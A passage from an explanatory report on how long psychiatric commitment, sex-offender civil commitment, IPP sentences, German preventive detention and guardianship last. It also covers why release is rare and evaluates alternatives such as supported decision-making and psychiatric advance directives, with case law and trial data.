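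Part of the difference comes from services that were never provided. A law President Kennedy signed in 1963 was supposed to create a national network of community mental health centers. Officials planned about 1,500, but only about half opened, and many concentrated on people with milder problems. In 1981 Congress cut the federal money and gave the rest to the states. No study has separated the effect of closing hospitals from the effect of failing to replace them, but people did much better where someone paid for housing and staff, as in London.

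New York has had both experiences. ProPublica's *Mentally Ill New Yorkers Seeking Independence Find Safety Net Has Holes* describes people who moved from large adult homes into their own apartments under a court order. More than two dozen struggled without enough support, and six died, including a man found naked during a blizzard. Dennis Culhane and colleagues studied a better-supported program in the same city, which gave housing and services to 4,679 homeless people with severe mental illness between 1989 and 1997. Participants spent less time in shelters, hospitals and jails than similar people outside the program. This saved about $16,300 a year for each home, which nearly covered the cost of the housing.

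## How long restrictions last and why release is rare

People leave protective confinement one at a time, when an order expires or someone decides to release them, unless the institution closes and everyone has to move. If nobody acts, an emergency hold ends within days, but a guardianship usually continues until the person dies.

### Time limits and burdens of proof

| Restriction | Usual limit | If nobody acts | Who has to prove their case |
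|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency hold | A few days | It ends | The hospital, if it wants more time |
| Civil commitment | Weeks to a year per order | It ends | The state, at each renewal |
| Mental health conservatorship in California | One year | It ends | The county at renewal; the person, if he asks for release earlier |
| Commitment after an insanity verdict | Often none | It continues | Usually the patient |
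| Special commitment after a sex-crime sentence | Usually none | It continues, with periodic reviews | Depends on the state; in Minnesota the person must first present evidence for release |
| Guardianship | Usually none | It continues | Usually the ward, at least at first |

To extend an order that has an end date, a hospital has to go back to a judge with current evidence, and a busy hospital may decide that an improving patient isn't worth a hearing. If the order has no end date, the person under it has to ask a court to end it, perhaps from a locked ward or while a guardian controls the money she would need for a lawyer.

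The outcome of a close case can depend on who has the burden of proof. A Californian under a mental health conservatorship who asks for release before the order comes up for renewal has to prove that he is no longer gravely disabled. At renewal, the county has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he still is. If the evidence is evenly balanced, he should therefore lose an early request for release but win at renewal.

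Guardianship could have an end date too. German courts must decide at least every seven years whether to extend or end an adult guardianship.

### *Jackson* and *Foucha*

Theon Jackson was 27, deaf and unable to speak, and had the mental level of a preschool child. In 1968 Indiana charged him with robbing two women of property worth nine dollars in total. Two doctors reported that he could not understand the charges and almost certainly never would. State law required a psychiatric institution to hold him until officials certified that he was sane, so he faced confinement for life.

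In *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the length of a commitment must bear "some reasonable relation to" its purpose. Indiana was holding Jackson to make him fit for trial. A state may therefore hold a defendant committed for that purpose only for the reasonable time needed to find out whether he is likely to become fit in the foreseeable future. If he isn't, the state has to begin ordinary commitment proceedings or release him.

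Later that month the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to Edward McNeil, whom Maryland had sent to its Patuxent Institution for examination. He refused to talk to the psychiatrists, so Maryland kept him there "for observation" for six years, past the end of his five-year sentence. The state argued that observation alone did not require a full hearing. The court ruled that a state may offer fewer safeguards for a short confinement only if it strictly limits how long the person is held.

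When the length of confinement depends on its purpose, it can last longer than a criminal sentence would. Michael Jones tried to steal a jacket in Washington, D.C., a crime with a maximum sentence of one year, and was found not guilty by reason of insanity. He could ask for release every six months, but he had to prove that he was no longer ill or no longer dangerous. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the hospital could keep him for more than a year, because the purpose was treatment and protection, and a person's crime does not determine how long their illness lasts.

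Terry Foucha had also been acquitted of a burglary in Louisiana on grounds of insanity. By 1988 his doctors agreed that he had recovered from what was probably a drug-induced psychosis. They thought he had an antisocial personality, which they did not regard as a mental illness. He had been in several fights in the hospital, and one doctor would not certify that he was safe. The trial court sent him back to the hospital because he had not proved that he wasn't dangerous.

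*Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992) reversed that decision by five votes to four. The Court held that a state may confine someone acquitted by reason of insanity only while he is both mentally ill and dangerous. Justice Byron White pointed out that many convicted criminals have a personality disorder that makes them likely to offend again. By Louisiana's reasoning, a state could keep them locked up after their sentences ended.

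### Commitment after a sex-crime sentence

Kansas passed a law in 1994 that allowed something close to this for sex offenders. It covers people who are likely to commit "predatory acts of sexual violence" because of a "mental abnormality" or a personality disorder. Leroy Hendricks was 62 and about to leave prison after ten years when the state invoked it against him. He had abused children repeatedly since the 1950s, and he testified that only his death would guarantee that he never did it again.

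The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), again by five to four. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a state need not use a psychiatrist's definition of mental illness, as long as the condition makes it hard for the person to control his behavior. The majority also held that the confinement was not punishment, so Kansas was not punishing Hendricks twice. One reason was that Kansas had to prove its case again, beyond a reasonable doubt, to hold him for more than a year. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, noted that Kansas had not offered Hendricks treatment until his prison term was nearly over, and he took the delay as a sign that treatment was not the real aim. The ACLU's *Supreme Court Upholds Kansas "Sexual Predator" Law* objected to using mental hospitals to lock up people regarded as dangerous.

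In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the court added that the state must prove a "serious difficulty" in controlling behavior, though not a complete inability. The requirement is meant to distinguish people who can be committed from ordinary repeat offenders, who must be released when their sentences end. It is hard to apply because no test shows whether someone who acted on an urge could have resisted it.

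These programs held over 6,000 people in 2022, according to a map by Sawyer (2023) for the Prison Policy Initiative. The counts in a chart in the June 2026 minutes of Minnesota Direct Care and Treatment (2026), which runs Minnesota's program, add up to about 4,500 people in 17 of 23 programs. The missing programs include those of Texas and Wisconsin, so the two figures are roughly consistent. Route Fifty's *For Some Convicted Sex Offenders, Finishing Their Sentences Doesn’t Mean They Get* (2023) reports that no federal office had ever collected national data on how many people these programs hold, what they cost or whether they work.

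### Minnesota and the *Karsjens* case

Minnesota holds more civilly committed sex offenders per resident than any other state. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Civil Commitment of Sex Offenders* (2011) found that the program's costs had nearly tripled in six years and that nobody had ever been discharged from commitment. The auditor warned that, without releases, detainees could sue over the adequacy of their treatment, as some already had. In July 2012 a federal judge, Donovan Frank, allowed the case to go ahead on behalf of everyone in the program. It became known as *Karsjens*, after the first plaintiff, Kevin Karsjens.

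After a six-week trial in 2015, Frank ruled that the program was unconstitutional. He found that it was holding some people who no longer met the criteria for commitment, and that the state could not know how many still met them because the program did not regularly assess everyone. An appeals court reversed his ruling in 2017. Frank had required the state to show that its law was narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose. The appeals court asked only whether the law had a rational connection to public safety and whether officials' behavior "shocked the conscience", and it concluded that the program passed both tests. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the remaining claims, about treatment and living conditions, failed in 2023. *Jackson*'s rule still applies to such programs, but it gives detainees little protection if a court requires only a rational connection.

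Releases have nevertheless become more common. A report from Mitchell Hamline School of Law (2024) counted 21 full discharges among 946 people committed by September 2023. By October 2026 there had been 52, according to the Minnesota Sex Offender Program's *Client Statistics* (2026). The courts had fully discharged 31 people in three years, more than in the previous three decades. They had also granted 160 provisional discharges, which let someone live outside the facility under supervision, and 74 people were living in the community.

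The facilities still held 758 people. Their average age was 54, 138 of them were over 65, and the oldest was 92. The *MSOP Fact Sheet* (2025) from the EndMSOP Coalition, which campaigns against the program, reports at least 105 deaths up to February 2025, compared with 28 full discharges. Detainees supplied the death count, and the comparison leaves out provisional discharges. Even if the count is somewhat too high, far more people had died in the program than had been fully discharged from it.

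### Imprisonment for public protection

England and Wales tried a similar policy in the criminal justice system. From April 2005, judges had to impose imprisonment for public protection (IPP) on offenders whom they considered dangerous but whose crimes did not deserve a life sentence. Each prisoner got a minimum term, called a tariff, which was often short. After that, the Parole Board could release him only if it was satisfied that he no longer had to be confined to protect the public. HMPPS (2025), the prison and probation service, says courts used the sentence more widely than intended. Parliament abolished it in December 2012, but not for people already serving it.

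The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026) shows that the number of IPP prisoners who had never been released peaked at 6,078 in June 2012. On 30 September 2026, almost 14 years after the sentence was abolished, 832 remained. The Law Gazette reports that the justice secretary told Parliament that month that 99% of them had passed their tariff, 80% by at least ten years.

Another 1,415 people were in prison in June 2026 because officials had recalled them after release, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026). Probation staff can recall someone for breaching a condition of release, even without a new crime. Russell Webster's *People recalled on IPP spend longer in prison* (2025) reports that people spend an average of 25 months in prison after a recall. A 2024 law ended the sentence for 1,742 people living in the community, about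 a fifth of everyone who ever received it.

A minister's written answer, *Prisoners* (Timpson, 2026), gives 92 self-inflicted deaths among IPP prisoners in custody by the end of 2025. The Prisoners' Advice Service's *Rate of self-harm for IPP prisoners 54% higher* reports 1,290 self-harm incidents per 1,000 IPP prisoners in 2025, compared with 837 per 1,000 for the whole prison population. People who get an indefinite sentence may be more troubled to begin with, but families blame the sentence. If they are right, the sentence can cause distress that delays release, since a parole panel has reason to hesitate before releasing someone who is visibly in distress.

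Regular reviews did not catch even a plain legal mistake. In 2006, Niki Dean Haycock got an IPP sentence for offenses that the IPP law did not cover. *Flaw in the IPP system* (Rozenberg, 2026) reports that Haycock spent nearly 18 years longer in prison than he could have expected under a correct sentence. The Parole Board released him briefly in 2023, but its job was to consider whether he was dangerous, not whether his sentence was lawful. The Court of Appeal freed him in August 2026. The body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice has since been reviewing IPP cases. By September, it had sent 25 to the Court of Appeal that year, according to The Justice Gap's *25 IPPs referred to Court of Appeal this year*.

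In May 2026 the government was still refusing to resentence these prisoners, saying each had to pass the Parole Board's test first (Richards, 2026, in *Sentencing*). In August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the sentence an injustice and promised to end it during the current Parliament. The announcement, *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is mostly about keeping other offenders in prison for longer.

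### Preventive detention in Germany

German courts can order that serious offenders be held in preventive detention after their prison sentences end. In 1986 a court sentenced a man known as M. to five years in prison for attempted murder and robbery, followed by preventive detention, which was then limited to ten years. Germany abolished the limit in 1998, including for people already detained, and M. stayed in prison after his ten years ended in 2001.

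In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated the Convention in two ways. The court that sentenced M. could have ordered only ten years of detention, so its judgment did not justify holding him for longer. The detention was also a penalty, even though Germany did not classify it as one, because M. lived in an ordinary prison with minor privileges and little special treatment. Germany therefore could not extend it retroactively. The U.S. Supreme Court had earlier decided that Hendricks's confinement was not punishment, partly because it gave more weight to Kansas's stated purpose than to the conditions of his confinement.

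Germany's constitutional court struck down the country's preventive detention system in 2011 and gave the legislature two years to replace it. Detainees now live in separate units with better conditions, and a court reviews each case every year, or every nine months once someone has been held for ten years. After ten years the court must end the detention unless there is still a danger that the detainee will commit offenses that seriously harm victims. If the institution does not offer adequate treatment, a judge can set a deadline of up to six months for it to do so. If it misses the deadline, continued detention becomes disproportionate. German authorities can therefore lose the power to hold someone by failing to treat him, whereas in Minnesota a detainee who gets poor treatment usually stays longer.

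### What people do after release

As with the Baxstrom and Dixon patients, the best evidence comes from people whom officials wanted to hold but could not.

In Washington State, Cheryl Milloy followed 135 sex offenders whom officials had recommended for special commitment but prosecutors had not petitioned to commit. She reported in 2007 that 23% were convicted of a new felony sex offense within six years. Jesus Padilla, a psychologist at a California state hospital, studied 93 men who had been held under that state's law and then released without finishing treatment. Police arrested six of them (6.5%) for a new sex crime over nearly five years, according to a 2018 article by Tamara Rice Lave and Franklin Zimring. In Germany, Michael Alex followed 77 people after attempts to detain them preventively had failed. About a third were convicted of a new crime, but few of a serious violent or sexual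 one.

Many sex crimes never reach a court, so the true rates must be higher. Padilla's men had also spent years in a hospital and were older on release, and sexual offending falls with age. Although at least three-quarters of Milloy's group had no recorded new sex felony in six years, her 23% is a serious risk, and it would be wrong to describe these programs as confining harmless people. In England, HMPPS says that fewer than 0.5% of offenders under supervision are convicted of a serious further offense, but that figure covers everyone on probation and does not measure how dangerous IPP prisoners are.

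In 2013, Lave and Justin McCrary compared states with and without these laws and found no discernible effect on the amount of sexual violence. A program could still prevent some crimes without noticeably changing the total, since people with no earlier conviction for a sex crime commit most of them. The law professor Eric Janus estimates that Minnesota's program cost $1.3 billion over 14 years (Janus, 2026, *Since 2012, Minnesota has spent $1.3 billion on an illusion of safety*).

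### Why so few people get out

Politicians, like doctors, can expect blame for releasing someone dangerous but not for detaining someone needlessly. In 2003 Minnesota's governor ordered state agencies not to discharge anyone from the sex offender program unless the law or a court required it, and his successor renewed the order in 2011, according to the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library. In November 2003 a man whom the state had released from prison that spring, without seeking his commitment, kidnapped and killed a student, Dru Sjodin. Prosecutors then sought many more commitments. A release petition takes about two years, and the program's staff have since proposed removing one step from the process. The proposal made no progress in the legislature, "largely due to the subject matter", according to the June 2026 minutes.

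Good behavior inside also counts for less than a detainee might expect, because a man who has followed the rules for ten years has done so under constant supervision, with no children or alcohol around. When committee members asked how Minnesota's program distinguishes real change from conformity, its clinical director said that staff look for deeper insight and consistent behavior over a long time, a standard that gives them a lot of discretion. The director's slides also list "highly litigious" among the traits of people in the first phase of treatment, so a man who sues over his confinement may appear to have barely begun. Long confinement itself also causes problems that staff then treat, and the same slides list institutionalization among the population's difficulties.

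Detainees often need something from the institution before they can leave it, such as a course, a transfer, a favorable report or a place to live, and the institution may be slow to provide it. Many IPP prisoners could not get onto the courses that would have helped them show that their risk had fallen. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found that three of them had been detained arbitrarily for this reason. HMPPS later acknowledged that 30% of IPP prisoners were not in the prison most appropriate to their needs, though it has since moved some of them. In Washington State, inspectors urged the agency that runs the special commitment center to correct a shortfall in treatment. The Spokesman-Review reports that the agency instead lowered its standard to five hours a week in 2012, and the inspectors had no power to stop it. O'Connor's refusals to release Kenneth Donaldson to a friend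 were an early example of this dependence.

About 45% of IPP oral hearings in recent years have ended in release, so a prisoner who gets a full hearing can have a fairly good chance. This suggests that delays before the hearing, and recalls after release, keep many people in prison who might persuade a panel to release them.

### Admissions and length of stay

Slow releases have a large effect on how many people a program holds. Suppose a program commits 20 people a year and keeps each of them for ten years. It holds 20 people after one year, 100 after five and 200 after ten. From then on, 20 people leave each year as 20 arrive, so the number stays at 200. If everyone stayed for 30 years, the program would grow for 30 years and settle at 600, although it never committed more than 20 people a year. When stays vary, the average works in the same way:

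number held = yearly admissions × average stay in years

California had about 81,000 detentions of up to 72 hours in 2023. Even if every one had lasted the full three days, the state would have held about 670 people on an average day (81,000 × 3 / 365). Minnesota's program holds more people than that with a tiny fraction of the admissions.

The formula also means that a new program looks misleadingly small. During its first ten years, a program with 30-year stays holds as many people as one with ten-year stays, so legislators won't see the difference in the budget until later.

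Stopping admissions doesn't quickly free the people already confined. The number of never-released IPP prisoners fell about 12.5% in the year to June 2026, from 978 to 856. If it keeps falling at that rate, about 520 will be left in March 2030. The Independent's *Secret prison documents shows government plan to tackle IPP scandal will fail* reports a matching official projection of at least 520, though the promised legislation could change that.

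### Restoration of rights under guardianship

Guardianships almost always end with the ward's death. Nobody knows how many end with the ward's rights restored, because most courts cannot separate restorations from other closed cases. The 2026 Senate bill's finding that restorations are very rare matches what judges and lawyers report, but it is not based on a national rate. A low rate is partly expected, since advanced dementia does not get better. It is harder to explain for people whose incapacity came from a stroke, a brain injury, a psychotic episode or an overdose, because many of them recover to some degree.

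Some wards do not know they can ask a court to end the guardianship, as Britney Spears said of herself. Others cannot hire a lawyer, or have a guardian who uses the ward's money to oppose them. Some states let a judge bar new petitions for months after one fails. A guardian can also cite a ward's paid bills and good health as evidence that the arrangement is working and should continue, or her mistakes as evidence that she still needs it. Because the guardian has made her decisions, she may have had no chance to show that she can make them herself. A limited order is easier to end because it leaves her some decisions to cite.

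In a 2017 study of restoration for the American Bar Association, Erica Wood, Pamela Teaster and Jenica Cassidy found that judges relied mainly on a recent clinical assessment, testimony from people who knew the ward's daily life, and their own impression of the ward in court. A petition is much easier to win if the guardian supports it. It also helps to have a lawyer who argues for what the client wants, and to reassure the judge by showing who will help with money or medical decisions afterwards.

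Procedural rules can make it easier to end a guardianship. The 2017 uniform act lets a ward start the process with an informal message to the court. Once she presents enough evidence to support ending the guardianship, whoever wants to keep it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that she still needs it. In Florida, anyone, including the ward, can file a "suggestion of capacity", and the judge must appoint a physician to examine her. If the physician finds that she has recovered and nobody objects, the judge restores her rights.

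## Supported decision-making and other alternatives

A ward who asks a judge to restore her rights is more likely to succeed if she can show who will help her afterwards. Supported decision-making relies on such help from the start. The person chooses one or more supporters, who can gather information, talk through the options with her and explain her decision to a bank or a hospital, but only she can make the decision.

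Most adults already get informal help with decisions from relatives and friends. A written supported decision-making agreement mainly affects outsiders. It can give a doctor a legal basis for sharing a person's records with their supporter, and a bank a reason to accept a decision they made with help. A power of attorney goes further, because the agent they appoint can act without them. If the person wants to rent an apartment, a supporter could explain the lease, an agent could sign it for them, and a guardian could refuse to let them live there.

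| Arrangement | Who chooses the helper | Who decides | How the person can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal help | The person | The person | At any time |
| Supported decision-making agreement | The person | The person | Usually at any time |
| Power of attorney | The person | The person or the agent | By revoking it while she has mental capacity |
| Guardianship | A judge | The guardian | By persuading a court |

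*Supported Decision Making in South America* (Vásquez Encalada, Bialik and Stober, 2021) traces supported decision-making to Canada, where an association for people with intellectual disabilities published the first principles in 1992. People now use the term for everything from signed agreements to peer support groups, so it is hard to say whether supported decision-making as a whole works.

### Article 12 and the 2014 General Comment

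The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) brought the idea into international law. Article 12 recognizes that people with disabilities have legal capacity on the same terms as everyone else, and obliges states to give them access to the support they may need to use it. It does not mention guardianship. But the experts who monitor the convention concluded in 2014 that guardianship has to end altogether. The argument in the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1 (2014)* (2014) goes roughly like this:

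1. Legal capacity, the standing to hold rights and act on them, belongs to everyone. Mental capacity, the skill of making decisions, varies from person to person.
2. Status, outcome and functional tests all treat a lack of skill as a reason to take away standing.
3. Even the functional test discriminates, because assessors apply it to people with disabilities. It also assumes that they can accurately judge what goes on inside another person's mind.
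4. A state must therefore respond to poor decision-making skills with support, and may not transfer the decision to someone else.

On this reading, limited guardianship also violates the convention, as does taking away someone's legal capacity for a single decision. A state that offers support but keeps guardianship as a fallback does not comply. The committee also rules out forced psychiatric treatment and placing someone in an institution on a guardian's consent.

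The distinction between standing and skill is sound. A man without a disability who gambles away his savings keeps the right to open another bank account. The point about reading minds is weaker, because the committee's own approach sometimes requires mind-reading too. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others must act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences. They could be as wrong about her wishes as an assessor could be about her reasoning.

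The committee's comments carry weight but do not bind states. When Canada and Australia ratified the convention, they declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions. The text gives their reading some support, since Article 12 requires measures affecting legal capacity to be proportional and to last "for the shortest time possible". That time limit would be odd for help that a person has chosen and can end herself. The United States has not ratified the convention (Kohn, 2021, *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*), so American advocates of supported decision-making have had to persuade state legislatures and judges.

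### Jenny Hatch

Their best-known case is that of Jenny Hatch, a Virginia woman with Down syndrome. She worked part time, volunteered for political campaigns and wanted to live with two friends, Kelly Morris and Jim Talbert. They took her in in 2012, but about two and a half months later they let a caseworker move her to a group home because they believed she could not otherwise qualify for a Medicaid waiver that would pay for services at home. Press Herald reports that she came back on August 6, after officials approved the waiver. Two days later her mother and stepfather filed for guardianship. They wanted her to live in a group home, which she opposed.

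The case went to trial in the summer of 2013, when Hatch was 29. Her lawyers argued that she could make her own decisions with help and did not need a guardian. If the court disagreed, she wanted her friends, not her parents, to help her. On August 2, Judge David Pugh refused to appoint her parents and ruled that she could live with Morris and Talbert, according to the ACLU.

Advocates celebrated the decision as a victory for supported decision-making, but Hatch did not get what she most wanted. Special Needs Answers' *Virginia Woman's Fight Against Guardianship Illustrates Dueling Theories of Guardianship Law* points out that the judge made her friends her guardians. He limited their powers, and the order lasted one year, during which they were to help her learn to make decisions with support. They were the helpers she would have chosen under a supported decision-making agreement, but as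 guardians she could not dismiss them.

The case is also fairly easy. Hatch could say clearly where she wanted to live, and Morris and Talbert were willing to take her in. A woman with the same abilities and no friends might have gone to the group home. Morris and Talbert also employed Hatch at their thrift store, so they had some financial interest in where she lived. Nobody suggested that they exploited her, but some states have since barred employers from acting as supporters.

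### The spread of laws

Texas passed the first American law on supported decision-making agreements in 2015. By April 2026, at least 24 states and the District of Columbia had such a law, according to the survey *State supported decision making laws and court decisions*. At least 18 states tell judges or petitioners to consider supported decision-making before guardianship, and at least 23 mention it in laws against discrimination in organ transplants. At least 40 states refer to it in some way. Kansas's governor signed a law on these agreements on April 7, 2026, under which people keep full legal authority over their decisions (Open Minds, *Kansas Establishes Supported Decision-Making Agreements For Adults With Disabilities*). Connecticut has asked a working group to report by the end of 2026 (Connecticut General Assembly, *Special Act No. 26-12*, 2026).

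These laws added an option but left guardianship in place, and a judge can still find that the option would not be enough. No one can say whether the laws have reduced the number of guardianships, because most states did not know how many they had beforehand.

Several other countries replaced their old systems.

| Country | What the reform replaced | What remains for people who cannot decide with support |
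|---|---|---|
| Peru (2018) | Court-ordered guardianship of people with disabilities | A judge can appoint a supporter for someone whose wishes nobody can establish |
| Colombia (2019) | Guardianship of adults with disabilities | A judge can assign support at a relative's request |
| Spain (2021) | Judgments of incapacity and full guardianship of adults | A judge can appoint a *curador*, who in exceptional cases may act on the person's behalf |
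| Ireland (2015 law, in force since 2023) | Wardship, under a lunacy statute of 1871 | A court can appoint a representative to make specified decisions |

Each of these four countries therefore still lets a court appoint someone to act for an adult without that adult's consent, so none fully meets the committee's demand. The reforms still made a difference. Courts in Colombia and Ireland had to review existing guardianships and wardships, a review that most American wards never get. In Spain, a judge must normally review each order within three years.

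Within days of the new law taking effect in September 2021, Spain's supreme court had to decide whether it allowed support to be imposed on someone who refused it. A man with a hoarding disorder had filled his apartment with garbage and stopped looking after himself, and he did not want help. His situation resembled that of Miss B. with her 14 dogs. Although the law was designed around people's wishes, the judges imposed a *curador* to get the apartment cleaned and arrange medical care. They reasoned that his disorder stopped him from seeing that he needed help, and that leaving him alone out of respect for his stated wishes would be a form of social cruelty.

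Laws about decision-making can also leave psychiatric detention unchanged. *Ireland’s Mental Health Bill 2024* describes a government bill, published a year after the capacity reform took effect, that continues to allow involuntary admission.

### Manipulation, silence and thin evidence

Someone who depends on a supporter for information is easy to steer. Suppose a son supporting his mother shows her a brochure for only one care home, the one near his house. She chooses it and signs the contract herself. The UN committee recognizes the danger of undue influence and defines it by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. But the son has been friendly and may not realize he is steering her. In the South American literature, supporters have reported pressure to consider relatives' wishes as well.

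Defenders reply that guardians can do much worse. April Parks could sell her wards' belongings without asking them, whereas a supporter needs the person's signature and can be dismissed by her. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also wants outsiders to be able to challenge a supporter who ignores the person's wishes. These are real advantages, but they are weakest for someone who trusts a dishonest supporter. She will see no reason to dismiss him and will sign what he gives her, which makes a theft look like a gift. A guardian at least has to file accounts that an examiner might read, while a supporter usually files nothing.

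Some people cannot express any wish, such as a man in a coma or a woman in the last stage of dementia. For them, the committee calls for the "best interpretation" of what they would want. If someone's opinions are known, this is close to substituted judgment and can go wrong in the same way. For others, there may be little to interpret beyond signs of comfort and distress. A helper who reads those signs and then chooses a hospital is making the decision, whatever the law calls him. But the standard still requires him to consider what this person seems to enjoy and avoid, not just which option is safest.

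The evidence doesn't settle these arguments. Vásquez Encalada and colleagues reviewed three pilot projects, none of which compared its participants with a control group.

- The Colombian pilot (2015–2016) worked with 23 adults in Bogotá. Each had five sessions of about two and a half hours to map the people who could support them and plan what they wanted from life. Some became more willing to speak up, and families changed how they helped. Most of the families said that legal services had advised them to seek guardianship.
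- The Peruvian pilot (2016–2018) had 20 participants in Lima. In interviews with outside evaluators, people with intellectual disabilities mostly reported being satisfied and more independent, though many struggled to reach their goals because they lacked effective support. People with mental health conditions came less regularly and valued meeting others like themselves.
- The Argentine pilot (2017–2019) followed 16 people in Mar del Plata, who discussed treatment, sexuality, property and living independently.

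These projects suggest that people like being asked, which matters, but they provide little evidence about situations in which a court would consider a guardian. None included anyone with high support needs. The Colombian report did not cover decisions with legal consequences, and few such decisions came up in Peru. Vásquez Encalada and colleagues themselves consider the evaluations too small to show which parts of the programs worked. The evidence for guardianship is no better, since no controlled trial has shown that it makes people safer. But equally weak evidence is not enough to justify abolishing guardianship, at least for people who would be in immediate danger without it.

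### Plans for a future crisis

Researchers have tested advance planning much more rigorously. Many people with a severe mental illness can make their own decisions most of the time but not during an episode, so they can record what they want while they are well. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, distinguishes three kinds of document. A *psychiatric advance directive* states a person's preferences for treatment in a future crisis, and she can write it alone. A *joint crisis plan* is a plan she and her clinicians agree on. A *self-binding directive* contains her consent to being detained or treated against her will later, and she cannot revoke it in the circumstances it was written for.

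The legal force of an ordinary directive varies by country. German doctors must honor a valid refusal of treatment, while English doctors can override one if the patient is detained under the Mental Health Act. A review of 42 studies with 4,633 participants found that patients rarely use directives to refuse all medication (*Patients Provide Clear Preferences When Completing Psychiatric Advance Directives, Systematic Review Indicates*), although some clinicians fear that patients will use them to refuse all treatment.

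The main randomized trials compared offering people help with a plan to providing usual care. The percentages are the share of people who were compulsorily admitted to hospital during follow-up.

| Trial | People | Follow-up | Offered a plan | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First English trial of joint crisis plans (2004) | 160 | 15 months | 13% | 27% |
| Larger English trial of joint crisis plans (2013) | 569 | 18 months | 18% | 20% |
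| Rotterdam (2014), court-ordered admissions | 212 | 18 months | 10% with a clinician's help, 16% with a patient advocate's | 26% |
| Zurich | 238 | 24 months | 28% | 43% |
| France (2022) | 394 | 12 months | 27% | 40% |
| English feasibility trial (2025) | 80 | 12 months | 26% | 32% |

An earlier London trial, in which patients filled in a booklet of preferences with help from researchers, also found no effect.

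The French trial has the clearest positive result. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) studied people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder in Lyon, Paris and Marseille. All had been hospitalized involuntarily within the past year and had the capacity to consent to the study. One group received a directive to fill in, covering treatment preferences, early signs of relapse and ways of coping. They could get help from a peer worker, a trained employee who had been a psychiatric patient. The other group learned about directives but had no peer worker. Over the next year, hospitals compulsorily admitted 53 of 196 people in the first group and 79 of 198 in the second. The first group also reported somewhat fewer symptoms and a greater sense of control.

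The two groups were almost equally likely to enter a hospital at all (36% and 40%). In the directive group, 17 people had only voluntary admissions, whereas everyone admitted in the control group had at least one compulsory admission. The directives therefore seem to have made people more willing to enter voluntarily, as Tinland and colleagues also conclude.

It is less clear that the documents themselves did this. Only 107 of the 196 people completed one, and staff followed a directive in a crisis in only 22 cases. The group had about 25 fewer people with a compulsory admission than it would have had at the control group's rate. Even if following a directive had prevented a compulsory admission in all 22 cases, that would not quite account for the difference. Talking to a peer worker may have helped by itself, and some of the difference may be due to chance. The psychiatrists also knew who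 was in which group, which could have influenced whether they recorded an admission as voluntary.

The main reason for doubt is the larger English trial, which involved 64 mental health teams (Barrett, Waheed and colleagues, 2013, *Randomised Controlled Trial of Joint Crisis Plans to Reduce Compulsory Treatment*). A senior nurse met each patient twice, the second time with the patient's psychiatrist. The small difference in compulsory admissions could easily have been due to chance. However, the trial does not rule out a useful effect. Only 20% of the control group were admitted compulsorily, compared with the 30% the researchers had planned for, so there were fewer admissions to prevent. The control group was also supposed to receive a written crisis plan as part of standard care.

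*Advance decision-making in mental health* compares the two English trials and finds that they differed mainly in how involved the clinicians were. In the first, most of the local teams knew the nurse who ran the meetings, and most clinicians joined the discussions. In the second, the facilitators were strangers and many clinicians had little interest. *Feasibility testing and preliminary trial of a crisis planning and monitoring intervention* (Johnson, Birken and colleagues, 2025) adds that teams in the larger trial made plans but rarely looked at them again. This explanation is plausible, but researchers proposed it after seeing the results. It would also mean that the plans work best in small trials run by enthusiasts, which is discouraging for a national health service.

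In Zurich, a psychologist phoned each patient every four weeks for two years, partly to stop them from forgetting the plan. That trial lost 33% of the planning group but only 14% of the control group, so the remaining patients in the two groups may not have been comparable. When researchers pooled the five trials published before the French one, plans reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25%. Without the Zurich trial, the reduction was 22% and no longer statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues adapted the Zurich program for England. Their result was in the same direction, but with 80 participants, their trial could only show whether a larger one was practical.

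The plans probably prevent some compulsory admissions, though perhaps not when overworked teams treat them as paperwork. *Interventions to reduce compulsory psychiatric admissions*, which pooled 13 trials, found that advance statements reduced compulsory admissions by 23%, but found no significant effect for orders that compel people to accept treatment in the community.

England's Mental Health Act 2025 provides for hospitals to offer such documents, which it calls "advance choice documents". *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a London trust that started early and had helped patients make 77 documents. Patients liked the process but doubted that anyone would find or follow the document in a crisis. Staff said they lacked the time.

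### Consenting now to being overruled later

Unlike the plans in these trials, a self-binding directive commits patients to accept treatment even if they later refuse it. People often call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has twice given away her savings during manic episodes. In April, when she is well, she signs a statement that if she sleeps less than four hours a night for three nights in a row and starts giving away money, her psychiatrist should admit her even if she objects. In October both things happen. She tells the psychiatrist that she feels better than she has in years and that she was wrong to sign.

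There is a good case for following her October wish. She is the one who would be locked in, and people can normally replace an earlier decision, as they do when they rewrite a will. The UN committee supports advance planning, but mainly for times when a person cannot communicate her wishes, and it insists on respect for people's decisions in a crisis. This woman is communicating clearly, so on the committee's reading her directive would not apply when she wanted it to.

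The case for following her April wish is that she expected to say this. In April she could remember what mania felt like and the harm it had done her. When the episode ends, she will probably have lost money and returned to the values she held in April. Her directive also rests on better evidence than most psychiatric predictions, because it is based on her own past episodes rather than the average patient's.

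Neither date settles the matter. If she had changed her mind in July, while she was well, her later wish should clearly count, even if she forgot to tear up the document. The April wish has a claim to priority only if the illness is producing the October refusal. Small changes to the story make a large difference:

- If she recalls the earlier episodes, accepts that she may lose her savings again and still prefers to stay home, she may have the capacity to refuse. Overruling her would then mean enforcing a contract against a competent adult.
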